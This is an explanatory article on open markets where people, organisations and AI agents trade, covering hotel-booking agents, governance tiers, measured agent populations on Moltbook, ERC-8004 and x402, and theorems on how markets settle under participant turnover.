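# Open multi-agent economies: why markets with changing AI participants are hard to predict and govern

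## What is an open multi-agent economy?

An open multi-agent economy is a set of markets in which people, organisations and AI agents trade with one another. Participants can join, leave and change trading partners, and no single party controls the whole. An AI agent here is software that uses an AI model to plan and act over many steps on someone's behalf. It chooses a next step, carries it out with the tools it has, looks at the result and repeats the process. The subject draws on computer scientists' long study of systems of many agents, usually with a fixed membership, and economists' long study of markets, usually with human traders in mind.

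The market for hotel rooms is becoming an open multi-agent economy. A traveller who wants a quiet room near the water can ask a personal AI assistant to find one, and it compares dozens of properties in seconds, according to PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Give Hotels a New Guest to Impress* (2026). Sellers also have agents, such as Booking.com's Lola, which books trips, restaurants and concert tickets, according to Dent's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The traveller is the personal assistant's principal, but Lola's principal is less clear because Lola takes requests from travellers and belongs to Booking.com.

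Many of these links still don't complete a sale. Radisson and Motel 6 became available in ChatGPT in July 2026, but both send travellers to their own websites to pay (Constantin, *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*, 2026). In August, Google was testing hotel booking by agents with a limited group of US users (Corry, *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units*, 2026).

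*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends the example to two assistants that want the same accommodation for the same date and negotiate for it through a third agent that handles the booking. One traveller cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. One assistant gives way in return for payment from the other, and can spend that money on another request that matters more to its user. Many thousands of such encounters produce aggregate outcomes, which are properties of the market as a whole that nobody chose, such as the average price of a room in August, how sharply that price fluctuates, and the share of bookings that passes through one platform.

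### Four properties

An open economy has different kinds of participants, with different principals. In one morning, a hotel may deal with a guest on the telephone, a guest's assistant and a tour operator. In a closed system, such as one company's fleet of agents, every agent works for the same owner. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of a programming team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer agent. The three do different jobs but have no aims of their own, so the team is the smallest unit that acts independently. An agent that seeks profit in a market can ignore or work against the aims of whoever runs the market.

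Participants also come and go. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of how agents predict each other's behaviour, found that virtually all the work it covered assumed a closed system, where all agents start together and their number stays constant. In an open system, agents may enter or leave at any time, possibly without telling the others. The owner of a fleet also adds and retires agents, but decides when to do so and can warn the remaining agents.

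Connections can change while the participants stay the same. The interaction network is the record of who can see, trade with or depend on whom at a given time. In a company's own fleet of agents, the owner decides these connections. In the hotel trade, companies that already sold rooms changed the network several times in 2026. The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026) reports that Accor joined Booking.com and Expedia inside ChatGPT in January, Booking.com reached Anthropic's assistant Claude in April, and Expedia opened its inventory to other companies' assistants in May. Control theorists distinguish such changes in links from changes in the set of agents, which *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (2019) treats as more radical.

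Finally, an open multi-agent economy has no central controller, meaning a party that can both see the whole system and direct or exclude every participant. A fleet is designed with one. In the hotel market, a booking platform has similar power over its own listings, but a hotel that loses its listing can still sell through another platform or its own website. The platform also can't see what happens elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when many users and organisations control the agents, there may be no party with access to the state of the whole system.

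An open multi-agent economy includes independent agents that meet on the open internet through ad hoc channels, with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes. Lee and colleagues exclude these agents from what they call an "AI agent society", a term they reserve for populations that operate under shared rules, because nothing binds such agents into a collective. Their definition is sensible for studying how a platform's rules work, but it leaves out the dealings that are hardest to govern.

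### People, AI agents and organisations

The three kinds of participant differ in ways that affect how a market behaves.

| | People | AI agents | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of decisions | Seconds to days | Up to thousands in an instant | Days to months, unless software decides |
| Cost of copying | No copying; training a successor takes years | Very low for the skill; computing power still costs money | High; a new branch needs staff and capital |
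| Lifespan | Decades | From a single task to no fixed end | Often longer than any employee's |
| Legal liability | Own liability | None of its own at present; a principal may be liable | Own liability, through registration |

Agents often act too quickly for people to supervise them live, and Tomašev and colleagues expect their speed to increase. They predict "high-frequency negotiation" because each user gains if an assistant can haggle more often and over smaller things. This would resemble high-frequency share trading, where algorithms respond to each other in fractions of a second.

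Cheap copying is the stranger difference. A hotel that hires a good negotiator gets one person, with one name, one history and one working day. With software these things come apart. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, observe that a developer can copy an agent's skill without copying its account or its contracts, and that an agent can exist for exactly one task. They ran a small simulation to show what follows. Sixteen providers, each with one exact copy of its planning skill, served eight customers who posted 64 route-planning tasks, with computing capacity for four at a time. The researchers ran the same scenario under three sets of rules:

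- Each copy is a new supplier that owns its skill, takes on work and earns the fee. The market ends with 40 participants.
- Each copy is licensed capacity. A temporary agent without an account does each task and disappears, and the original owner collects the fee. The market ends with 24 participants, and 64 temporary agents have passed through it.
- Each copy is a successor that shares its source's standing commitments but not its money. The market again ends with 40 participants, 16 of them successors that share duties with their source.

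All 64 tasks ran identically in the three versions, down to the completion times. The versions differed only in who counted as a participant, who owed the work and who earned the money. Every task succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a shared duty fails. But it does show that the number of participants in an agent market depends partly on the rules for counting them.

Copies of an AI agent also share its faults. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, warn that when firms use the same agent many times over, its mistakes do not average out. A thousand copies of one assistant may all misread a hotel listing in the same way, whereas a thousand travellers who misread it would make different errors, some of which would cancel out.

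Liability depends on legal institutions that states have built for people and firms but not yet for agents. Hadfield and Koh trace these institutions back to the Qin dynasty, which imposed legal surnames as early as the 4th century BCE so that it could tax people. Today, a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. Hadfield and Koh see two ways to extend liability to what agents do. A state could require each agent to have a registered person or firm that answers for all its actions. But the law rarely holds anyone liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and instructions to agents are becoming very general, which makes their actions harder to foresee. Alternatively, a state could grant agents legal personhood, with assets in their own name that a court could seize. Until a state does one of these, the threat of a lawsuit can influence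 an agent only through its principal, and only if someone can find that principal.

### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. A sandbox economy is intentional if someone built it for a purpose, such as testing agents safely, and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. Its permeability is the degree to which it and the wider economy affect each other.

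A laboratory market where agents trade with play money is intentional and close to impermeable, so a price collapse there would have little effect outside it. The hotel market is emergent and highly permeable, because the rooms and the money are real. The term "sandbox" adds little here, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully permeable, emergent sandbox is in practice the same as agents taking part in the ordinary economy. They keep the term to compare that outcome, which they think is where things are heading, with ones that people might design. A completely sealed economy would be useless, since no one outside could get anything from it. An intermediate design would give agents their own currency, exchangeable for ordinary money under some supervision, so that problems among the agents would spread less easily to the wider economy.

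They call permeability a controllable design variable but also say that no single actor controls it. Both can be true only if control is joint. Suppose one hotel chain refuses all bookings by agents. Its rivals still accept them, so travellers with assistants go to the rivals, and the chain's remaining guests compare its rates with prices that agents helped to set. The chain loses business, and the market stays almost as permeable as before. Because permeability depends on many such choices, changing it is a collective action problem. Each party might prefer a more insulated market, but none can bring it about alone and each loses by trying. Anyone who wants to use permeability as a policy tool faces the same problem.

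### Three tiers of governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents when they interact. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, either agreed among themselves or taken from a platform. Open environments have no common authority, and the only rules are those that participants have adopted voluntarily.

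A hotel chain could pass through all three. It might start with two of its own agents, one that handles enquiries and passes requests to another that makes reservations. If something goes wrong between them, the chain can redesign either one. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company's chatbot forwards a contractor's travel request as free text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The company can prevent this by making both agents use a form with a compulsory field for the departure airport. The hotel chain might next connect its reservations agent to a booking platform where other firms' agents also trade. It would then govern only its own agent and rely on the platform's terms and technical standards for the rest. If it later let the agent deal with any agent on the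 web, it could no longer count on a platform to vouch for the other side. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty in that setting as a possible adversary.

In this account, the chain moves from one tier to the next through its own decisions about where to deploy agents, and adopting a more capable model does not change its tier. But Reid and colleagues also warn that the chain can change tiers without deciding to. A service desk meant for human guests starts dealing with an outside agent as soon as a guest sends an AI assistant to it. This interaction falls under federated governance if the guest has logged in, accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to follow them. Otherwise, it belongs to the open tier. The chain may not know which tier it is in, because an assistant can use the same web page as a person and need not identify itself.

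An organisation in the open tier can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, in which case the agent loses much of its usefulness, or it can share standards for identity and reputation with other organisations. The second option is a form of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities make rules within one domain. Reid and colleagues judge that most of the necessary infrastructure is immature.

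### Equilibrium and turnover

Economists usually predict a market's aggregate outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Suppose three hotels beside a conference centre each charge 120 euros. A hotel that cut its price to 110 would fill a few more rooms, but not enough to make up for the lower rate, and one that raised its price to 130 would lose too many guests. So all three stay at 120, whether or not that price is good for the guests. An observer who knew the hotels' costs and how guests respond to prices could have predicted this.

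Economists worked out the standard results about markets for human buyers and sellers, and Hadfield and Koh ask how far those results hold when AI agents make the choices. An agent's purchases never match its principal's wishes exactly. In their analysis, prices can still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes, so their mistakes may not be independent. Tomašev and colleagues add that when agents keep adapting to each other, even identifying the equilibria may be difficult.

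Arrivals and departures complicate the market further. Turnover is the share of participants replaced in a given period. If 200 assistants are active in a market at the start of a month, and 50 of them leave and 50 new ones arrive by the end, turnover is 25% a month even though the market's size is unchanged. The effect of turnover depends on how fast it is compared with the time the market needs to settle. *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that the usual analysis, which assumes fixed membership, is justified when arrivals and departures happen on a different time scale from the process under study. Large systems tend to break that condition because the process takes longer and someone is more likely to come or go while it runs. If each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving on any day, a market of ten agents loses one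 about every ten days, and a market of 10,000 loses about a hundred a day.

Turnover is also hard to measure because it depends on who counts as a participant. In Gurney and Morstatter's licensing version, counting only account holders gives 24 participants throughout and no turnover, but including the temporary agents adds a new participant for every task. An economy can also change while its list of members stays the same. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on agents that learn in open systems, distinguishes changes in which agents are present from changes in the tasks on offer and changes in the agents' own goals or abilities. For example, a developer can replace the model behind a travel assistant without changing its name or account, so hotels deal with a different negotiator even though no one has entered or left.

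## Who takes part in AI-populated markets today, and how fast do participants change?

In September 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that consumers were using AI agents to find products far more than to pay for them (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). By late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that agents were still making few purchases and that Visa saw more promise in payments between businesses. The partners are companies, so their number gives little idea of how many agents pay for things or how often.

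Even if these purchases become common, many of them won't create a market of agents. When an agent fills in a shop's checkout form at the posted price, the shop still has the same customer. In a market of agents, software on both sides decides whether to trade and on what terms. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, found that companies rarely connect agents to one another deliberately. The agents that companies offer to customers mostly process documents or answer questions by following a handbook. Consumers have begun to send their own agents to use these services, partly because they don't need a compliance department's approval.

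Researchers have mostly counted agents using public records from a social network for agents, directories of agents and their tools, and blockchains. These records are not a representative sample of agent commerce, and anyone with something to promote can easily add entries.

### Who takes part?

Membership figures for Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026, illustrate how hard it is to count agents, although the site isn't a market. Its members run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on a user's computer, connects to messaging apps and works through a checklist every 30 minutes. At one point the homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). In *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the security company Wiz report that they got into the site's database within minutes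 and found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and people could post while posing as agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", Fortune (2026) reported.

Most of the 1.5 million registered agents also had not posted or commented by 6 October. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 that had, about 12% of the total.

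The number of agents can therefore overstate the number of independent participants, because an owner with 88 agents can give them all the same instructions. In a market, they might look like 88 buyers when one person is supplying all the money, and if that person loses interest, all 88 leave on the same day. The count of 17,000 owners is probably closer to the number of independent decision-makers, but it dates from the site's first days and doesn't show how much each owner decides. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), human-written files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners probably give their agents much more freedom than others. Lee and colleagues argue that agents with little autonomy form a society of their operators, and they include the trading algorithms on financial exchanges in this category. Outsiders can't tell how autonomous a given Moltbook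 account is. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents, could not establish whether any particular one was autonomous, directed by a person or actually a person.

Moltbook's membership also doesn't measure how many OpenClaw agents exist, because a copy of OpenClaw can run without joining Moltbook, and the owner of one copy can open many accounts.

Agent registries have the same problem. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on a blockchain so that strangers can look them up before dealing with them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. Many entries are near-copies, and 77% of the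 98,702 agents with a usable description shared one of 50 texts. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. Some of this concentration is harmless, since one platform's account registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them to separate addresses.

Payments might seem better evidence than registrations, because money changes hands. x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay a website a small sum for data or computing, usually in a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator enters each payment on a blockchain and covers the fee. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base, up to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total or about 32 cents each, from 491,587 wallets. Then they traced where the money came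 from and where it went:

- In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within the same two seconds.
- Another 64% passed between wallets with a common source of funds or a suspiciously similar address. One operator's 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the original funder.
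- The remaining 15% reached a recipient with no known link to the payer.

Ling and colleagues call only the self-payments and closed loops fictitious, because a platform that keeps wallets for real customers could also produce many payments among linked wallets. They put genuine independent trade somewhere between $187,861, the amount that an unlinked payer demonstrably sent to an advertised service, and $20.3 million, which is still less than half of the headline value. Operators have a reason to inflate the number of payments, since public rankings order services by it and the facilitator's subsidy makes each extra payment almost free. It takes 112 paying wallets to account for more than half of the payments, but only three operators when wallets are grouped by who controls them.

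There are also few sellers. The main x402 catalogue listed 25,163 paid resources on Base, but these had just 811 distinct payment recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

Tool directories show what agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 under the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Two thirds of the tools, and 90% of downloads, were for software development. The share of use that went to tools for taking actions, such as sending an email or controlling a browser, rose from 27% to 65%. Servers that can execute payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, many of them for cryptocurrency. More agents could therefore trade if their owners wished, but downloads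 don't show whether an agent ever used the tool.

AI now also helps build the tools, which are offered through small programs called servers, each with one or more tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Assistance can range from a few lines of code to nearly the whole program, so the 62% figure doesn't show how many servers agents published by themselves. But the supply of new tools depends less and less on the number of available human programmers.

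### How many join and leave?

De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active on Moltbook each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 40 days and reports that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped. It counted an agent as stopped after two days of inactivity, so one that posted twice a week could be included. The longer record from De Marzo and colleagues still confirms the steep decline. Neither study measures turnover in the sense of replacement, since most of the agents that left were not replaced.

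On x402, the number of wallets that made payments on Base fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 118,764 in November, 46,791 in December and 14,581 in January. Even if every January payer had also paid in December, at least 69% of December's payers made no payment in January. Payment volume alone would have hidden November's one-third drop in payers, because the average payer went from 23 payments in October to 541 in November, and total payments rose sharply.

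Estimates of how long participants stay depend on which wallets are included. Ling and colleagues found that 73% of all paying wallets were active on only one day, compared with 6% of those that paid advertised services. Fictitious payers stayed longest. Among wallets that lasted more than a week, 94% of fictitious payers lasted more than four weeks, compared with 59% of wallets that paid advertised services. Many fake participants can therefore make a market look more stable than its real customers are. Wallets are also an imperfect proxy for agents, because one agent can use several wallets and several agents can share a wallet.

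Researchers know when agents join registries but very little about when they leave. Ethereum gained over 13,000 ERC-8004 agents on the first day and few afterwards, whereas BNB Smart Chain settled at around 1,000 new agents a day. Xiong and colleagues found that 53% of Ethereum registrations had never pointed to a file describing the agent. But an agent that worked for a month before its owner switched it off could still have a valid entry.

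### Who deals with whom?

Agents in these systems mostly don't have relationships with one another. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that when one agent replied to another, the second agent ever replied to the first in only 3.3% of cases, while studies of human online communities commonly report 30 to 60%. More than 90% of the agents that posted never commented under their own posts.

The x402 payments form a set of stars, each with a hub that receives money from its own group of wallets. The 20 largest stars carry 93% of all payments, and a typical pair of large hubs has no payers in common. Money almost never flows back along a link or onward through a chain of traders. This pattern is evidence that x402 is not yet a marketplace where agents buy from and sell to each other. Ordinary shops and their customers would also form stars, as Ling and colleagues point out, so the shape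 alone is not evidence of fraud.

These connections can change suddenly because a few operators account for most of them. In June 2026, one wallet began paying one recipient, and the daily number of payments rose by nearly 400,000.

### Who can exclude a participant?

Card payments have the clearest gatekeepers. A card network can decline to work with an AI company, an issuing bank can refuse a payment, and a shop can block an agent from its site, though shops' power to do this is now disputed in several places. None of them can stop the agent from paying another way.

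x402 has no such gatekeeper on paper. There are 30 known facilitators, so a payer that one of them turns away can try another. But the largest relays 64% of the payments on Base, and its decisions affect everyone. When it started to charge a fee on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by nearly 700,000, the largest lasting drop in the period. Several big operators wound down later that month, so the fee may not explain all of the fall.

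Moltbook comes closest to having a central controller, even though thousands of people own its agents. Every 30 minutes, each agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a redesign of this checklist in early March halved daily posts. General encouragement, such as a request to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Owners can disconnect their agents, but while an agent stays connected, the site's operators can change its behaviour within the hour.

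### Where turnover data is missing

None of the systems has all four properties together with a proper measurement of turnover.

| System | Different principals | Open entry and exit | Changing connections | No central controller | Turnover data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments by agents | Yes | Partly; AI companies join as partners | Probably; no public record | No, within one card network | None public |
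| Moltbook | Yes, with about 88 agents per owner early on | Yes | Yes, mostly one-way | No; the site sets the checklist | Activity over time, but not replacement |
| OpenClaw agents in general | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | None |
| ERC-8004 registries | Yes, with concentrated ownership on two of three blockchains | Yes | Not measured for trade | Yes | Arrivals only |
| x402 payments | Yes, but three operators dominate | Yes | Yes | Mostly; one facilitator has great influence | Monthly payers, from which a minimum exit rate follows |
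| Tool directories | Yes | Yes, for publishers | Downloads only | Yes | Additions only |

To measure turnover, researchers need to recognise the same participants at two dates and know which of them share a principal. Public blockchains make the first part possible. Ling and colleagues plan to release their data and code, which would let others count how many of one month's payers return the next month. Identifying shared principals is harder, because an operator can open new wallets at will, and shared funding suggests shared control but doesn't prove it. Card networks, banks and AI companies own the records of card purchases. No dataset discussed here tracks how often developers replace the model behind an account that keeps its name.

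## Can a market settle when its participants keep changing?

Data on turnover in agent markets is scarce, but mathematicians can still work out how much turnover a market could withstand. With steady turnover, individual prices and allocations usually keep changing, but welfare, the total value participants get from their trades, can stay within a known factor of the best achievable. Under stricter conditions, the whole market stays within a known distance of an equilibrium that moves as participants come and go.

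### Why standard results assume a fixed population

Suppose 1,000 delivery agents each choose a route every morning, and the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of agents on it. Game theorists call this a linear congestion game. The best plan is the assignment of routes with the lowest total delay, though no agent needs to know it. The agents learn from experience until they have no regret, meaning none of them would have done better on average by sticking to any single route.

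That is enough to limit the actual total delay, A, relative to the lowest possible total, L. Suppose each agent in turn switches to its route in the best plan while all the others keep their current routes. With linear delays, the delays the agents would face after switching add up to at most (5/3)L + (1/3)A. No agent regrets staying put, so A can't be higher than this sum, which means A ≤ (5/2)L. The ratio of 5/2 is the game's price of anarchy, which compares the worst result of self-interested play with the best achievable result.

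The proof works only if each agent's route in the best plan stays the same long enough for the agent to learn from experience whether that route would have been better. Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, point out that one new participant can change the best allocation for everyone. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have hotel rooms 1, 2 and 3, each would also accept the next higher-numbered room, and room 4 is empty. If a new guest wants only room 1, the best allocation moves all three.

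In a large market, participants change almost every round. If 1,000 participants each leave with probability 0.01 per round and newcomers take their places, about 10 are replaced each round, even though a participant stays for 100 rounds on average. The chance that nobody leaves in a given round is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The simplest remedy would be to announce every change and let all participants restart their learning. Lykouris and colleagues calculate that this would require the probability of leaving to be around ε²/n per round, where n is the number of participants and ε is the acceptable share of welfare lost. For 1,000 participants and a 10% loss, that is 0.00001, a thousand times lower than in the example.

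### How much turnover can welfare withstand?

Lykouris and colleagues prove that much more turnover is tolerable. In their model, the same game takes place round after round. After each round, every participant leaves with probability p, independently of the others and for reasons outside the game, and a newcomer fills the place at once. Nobody announces the changes. The newcomers can want anything at all, so the results cover even the most awkward sequence of arrivals. Average welfare over time stays high if three conditions hold:

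- Every participant learns with low adaptive regret.
- A single round of the game has a low price of anarchy, by a proof like the one for roads.
- For each round there is an allocation close to the best one, and each participant's own part in it rarely changes from round to round.

Adaptive regret is stricter than ordinary regret because it applies to every stretch of time as well as to the whole. Suppose an agent chooses between two suppliers for 100 rounds. Supplier A charges 1 euro per round for the first 50 rounds and 3 euros afterwards, and supplier B does the reverse. An agent that always uses A pays 200 euros, the same as it would have paid with B, so its ordinary regret is zero. But in the last 50 rounds it pays 150 euros where B would have charged 50, so its adaptive regret is 100 euros. To avoid this, a learner has to give less weight to old experience.

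Learning also takes time. The algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues use keeps regret over any stretch of rounds to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of options. With 20 options and the formula's constant set to 1 (its true value is below 2), the upper bound on average regret is 28% of the largest possible loss over the first 100 rounds and 3.5% over 10,000 rounds. The guarantee is therefore loose for an agent that stays for only 100 rounds.

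The paper's new idea is the condition about stable allocations. One arrival may change the best allocation for everyone, but a slightly worse one may barely change. In the hotel example, a cautious rule would turn the new guest away and leave Anna, Ben and Carla where they are, serving three guests where four were possible. Lykouris and colleagues use a rule of this kind for auctions. It hands out items in order of how much buyers value them, treats similar values as equal and breaks ties in favour of whoever already holds the item. It always achieves at least about half of the best possible welfare. For other games they borrow from differential privacy, a set of methods for computing results from personal data so that no one person's data affects the results much. Replacing one participant then hardly changes what the others get. These allocations appear only in the proof, as a benchmark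 that participants can learn to match, so no one has to run the procedures in the market.

The cost of turnover then follows from how often a participant's part in the benchmark changes. The average loss from imperfect learning grows with the square root of this frequency, so a benchmark that changes four times as often doubles the loss. Lykouris and colleagues work out the results for four kinds of game:

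| Game | Guarantee, approximately | What limits the turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions where each buyer wants one item | At least 1/4 of the best welfare | The spread of buyers' values; the number of buyers doesn't matter |
| Bandwidth shared in proportion to bids | At least 1/4 of the best welfare | The spread of values and how quickly extra bandwidth loses value |
| Linear congestion games | At most 5/2 of the lowest cost | Mainly the number of roads; the number of users matters little |
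| Large markets with many copies of each item | At least 1/2 of the best welfare | The number of kinds of item and the spread of values; the number of buyers matters little |

In the auctions, the factor of 4 comes from multiplying a price of anarchy of 2 by another 2 for the cautious allocation rule.

The permitted probability of leaving hardly falls as the market grows, and in that sense Lykouris and colleagues are right to call the tolerable turnover surprisingly high. But the actual probabilities are small. Suppose an auction sells 100 items over a million rounds, the lowest value any buyer places on an item is half the highest, and each buyer has 2,000 possible bids. With the learning constant again at 1, their formula permits a probability of leaving of about 3 in a million per round, even for a guarantee of only one eighth of the best welfare. The example market's 1% is some 3,000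 times higher. For congestion games the limit falls with the tenth power of the number of roads, and with ten roads that factor alone is one in ten billion. The theorem covers the worst case and gives a sufficient condition, so a market that exceeds these limits may still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Whether a market settles depends on turnover per round, so it helps if agents trade quickly. For an agent that bids once a second, an average stay of about 300,000 rounds lasts less than four days. An assistant that books one holiday and then leaves takes part in only one round, so it has no chance to use anything it learns.

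Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, raised the limit on turnover. They measure each learner against a slightly easier benchmark, a cost a few per cent above that of the best choice. Each change in the benchmark then adds a roughly fixed amount to the learner's loss, whereas in the earlier analysis the loss kept growing with time. The permitted turnover rises by a factor of 1/γ, where γ is the lowest value or cost as a share of the highest. If the lowest value is a tenth of the highest, the market can withstand ten times as much turnover. A sharper price of anarchy also improves the guarantee for auctions where each buyer wants one item, to 1/3.16 of the best welfare.

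Foster and colleagues also show that a very simple algorithm is good enough. It keeps a weight for each option, lowers the weights of options that performed badly, and then moves all the weights slightly closer together. This last step keeps every weight well above zero, so an option that was bad for a thousand rounds can recover quickly once it becomes good.

These theorems don't predict particular prices or allocations. Lykouris and colleagues say they aimed to predict only properties of outcomes, such as efficiency. The guarantee is for average welfare, so a few rounds can still be terrible. It also doesn't determine who benefits. Welfare includes the sellers' revenue, so if the same guests get the same rooms, welfare is the same at 60 euros a night as at 120. A regulator who cares about what travellers pay would therefore learn little from a bound on welfare.

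### Turnover as a disturbance

Control theorists ask how far a system strays from its equilibrium, which is closer to what most people mean by settling. They start with a system that contracts, meaning that if its membership stayed fixed, every step would shrink the distance between any two possible states by at least some factor c. They then treat each arrival or departure as a disturbance that pushes the system away from equilibrium.

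Suppose prices in a market are 50 euros away from equilibrium, c is 0.9 and turnover adds a disturbance d of up to 1 euro per step. After one step, prices are at most 46 euros away, because contraction reduces 50 to 45 and turnover adds up to 1. This maximum gap keeps shrinking toward d/(1 − c), or 10 euros, where the two effects cancel out. If c is 0.99, the market corrects itself more slowly, and the same disturbance can keep prices 100 euros away.

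Franceschelli and Frasca, in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, give exact conditions for a bound of this kind. The equilibrium in their theorem is the point that the system would reach if its members, links and outside inputs all froze at that moment, and it moves whenever any of them change. They require four things:

- With everything else fixed, each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most γ, which is less than 1.
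- The equilibrium moves by at most B per step.
- Newcomers arrive close enough to the equilibrium to add at most H per step.
- The number of participants never falls in one step below β² times its previous level, where β is greater than γ.

A system that starts near its equilibrium then stays within about (B + H)/(1 − γ/β) of it. If the number of participants is constant, β is 1 and this bound becomes d/(1 − c), where the disturbance d is B + H.

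The condition on size becomes stricter as γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.9, a market may lose almost 19% of its participants in one step, but with γ at 0.99 it must lose less than 2%. The number of x402 payers fell 69% between December and January, or about 3.7% a day if the decline was even. If a market with daily steps shrank at that rate, it would meet the condition at 0.9, with a bound about a fifth wider than at constant size, but would fail it at 0.99.

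The bound can also be much larger than the actual distance from equilibrium. Distances in the theorem are root-mean-square averages across participants, so if 1% of participants are new at each step and each newcomer's price is 50 euros off, H is 5 euros. With γ at 0.9 and an equilibrium that does not move, the bound is 50 euros, which is uninformative because no participant was ever further away than that. If the participants who leave are typical of the rest, a direct calculation gives about 11 euros. Franceschelli and Frasca found a similar gap when they simulated a network that began with 200 agents, each trying to track the average of everyone's input. At each step, one agent left with probability 0.06 and one joined with probability 0.1. The inputs lay between 0 and 1, but the theorem gave a bound of 17.4, and the actual distance appeared to be well below it. With a fixed set of 200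 agents, the same system reached its equilibrium to the limit of the computer's precision.

These results all assume contraction, which may not hold in a market. If two hotels each respond to a 10-euro change in the other's price by changing their own by 9 euros, disturbances die out, but if they respond with 11 euros, disturbances grow even when no one enters or leaves. A contracting system also has exactly one equilibrium for a given set of members, so the results don't cover markets that could settle in several places, such as on either of two rival platforms.

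### How far participants can agree

Prices depend partly on what participants believe, and newcomers bring new beliefs. In *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Hendrickx and Martin (2017) studied a simple model of this in which two randomly chosen agents meet and both adopt the average of their estimates. All the estimates eventually become equal if membership is fixed, but they never do if agents are replaced, because each newcomer has a fresh estimate. In a large system, the variance of the agents' estimates levels off at p times the variance of newcomers' estimates, where p is now the number of replacements as a share of all meetings and replacements.

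If newcomers' estimates of a fair room price typically differ by 20 euros and one event in 20 is a replacement, estimates across the market will typically differ by about 4.50 euros. If agents talk more often, so that only one event in 100 is a replacement, the difference drops to 2 euros. The size of the market makes almost no difference to these figures. *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to systems whose size varies. In these systems, the lasting disagreement depends mostly on how many meetings an agent has before it leaves. If agents keep arriving and none leave, disagreement fades towards zero because each newcomer is a smaller part of the whole.

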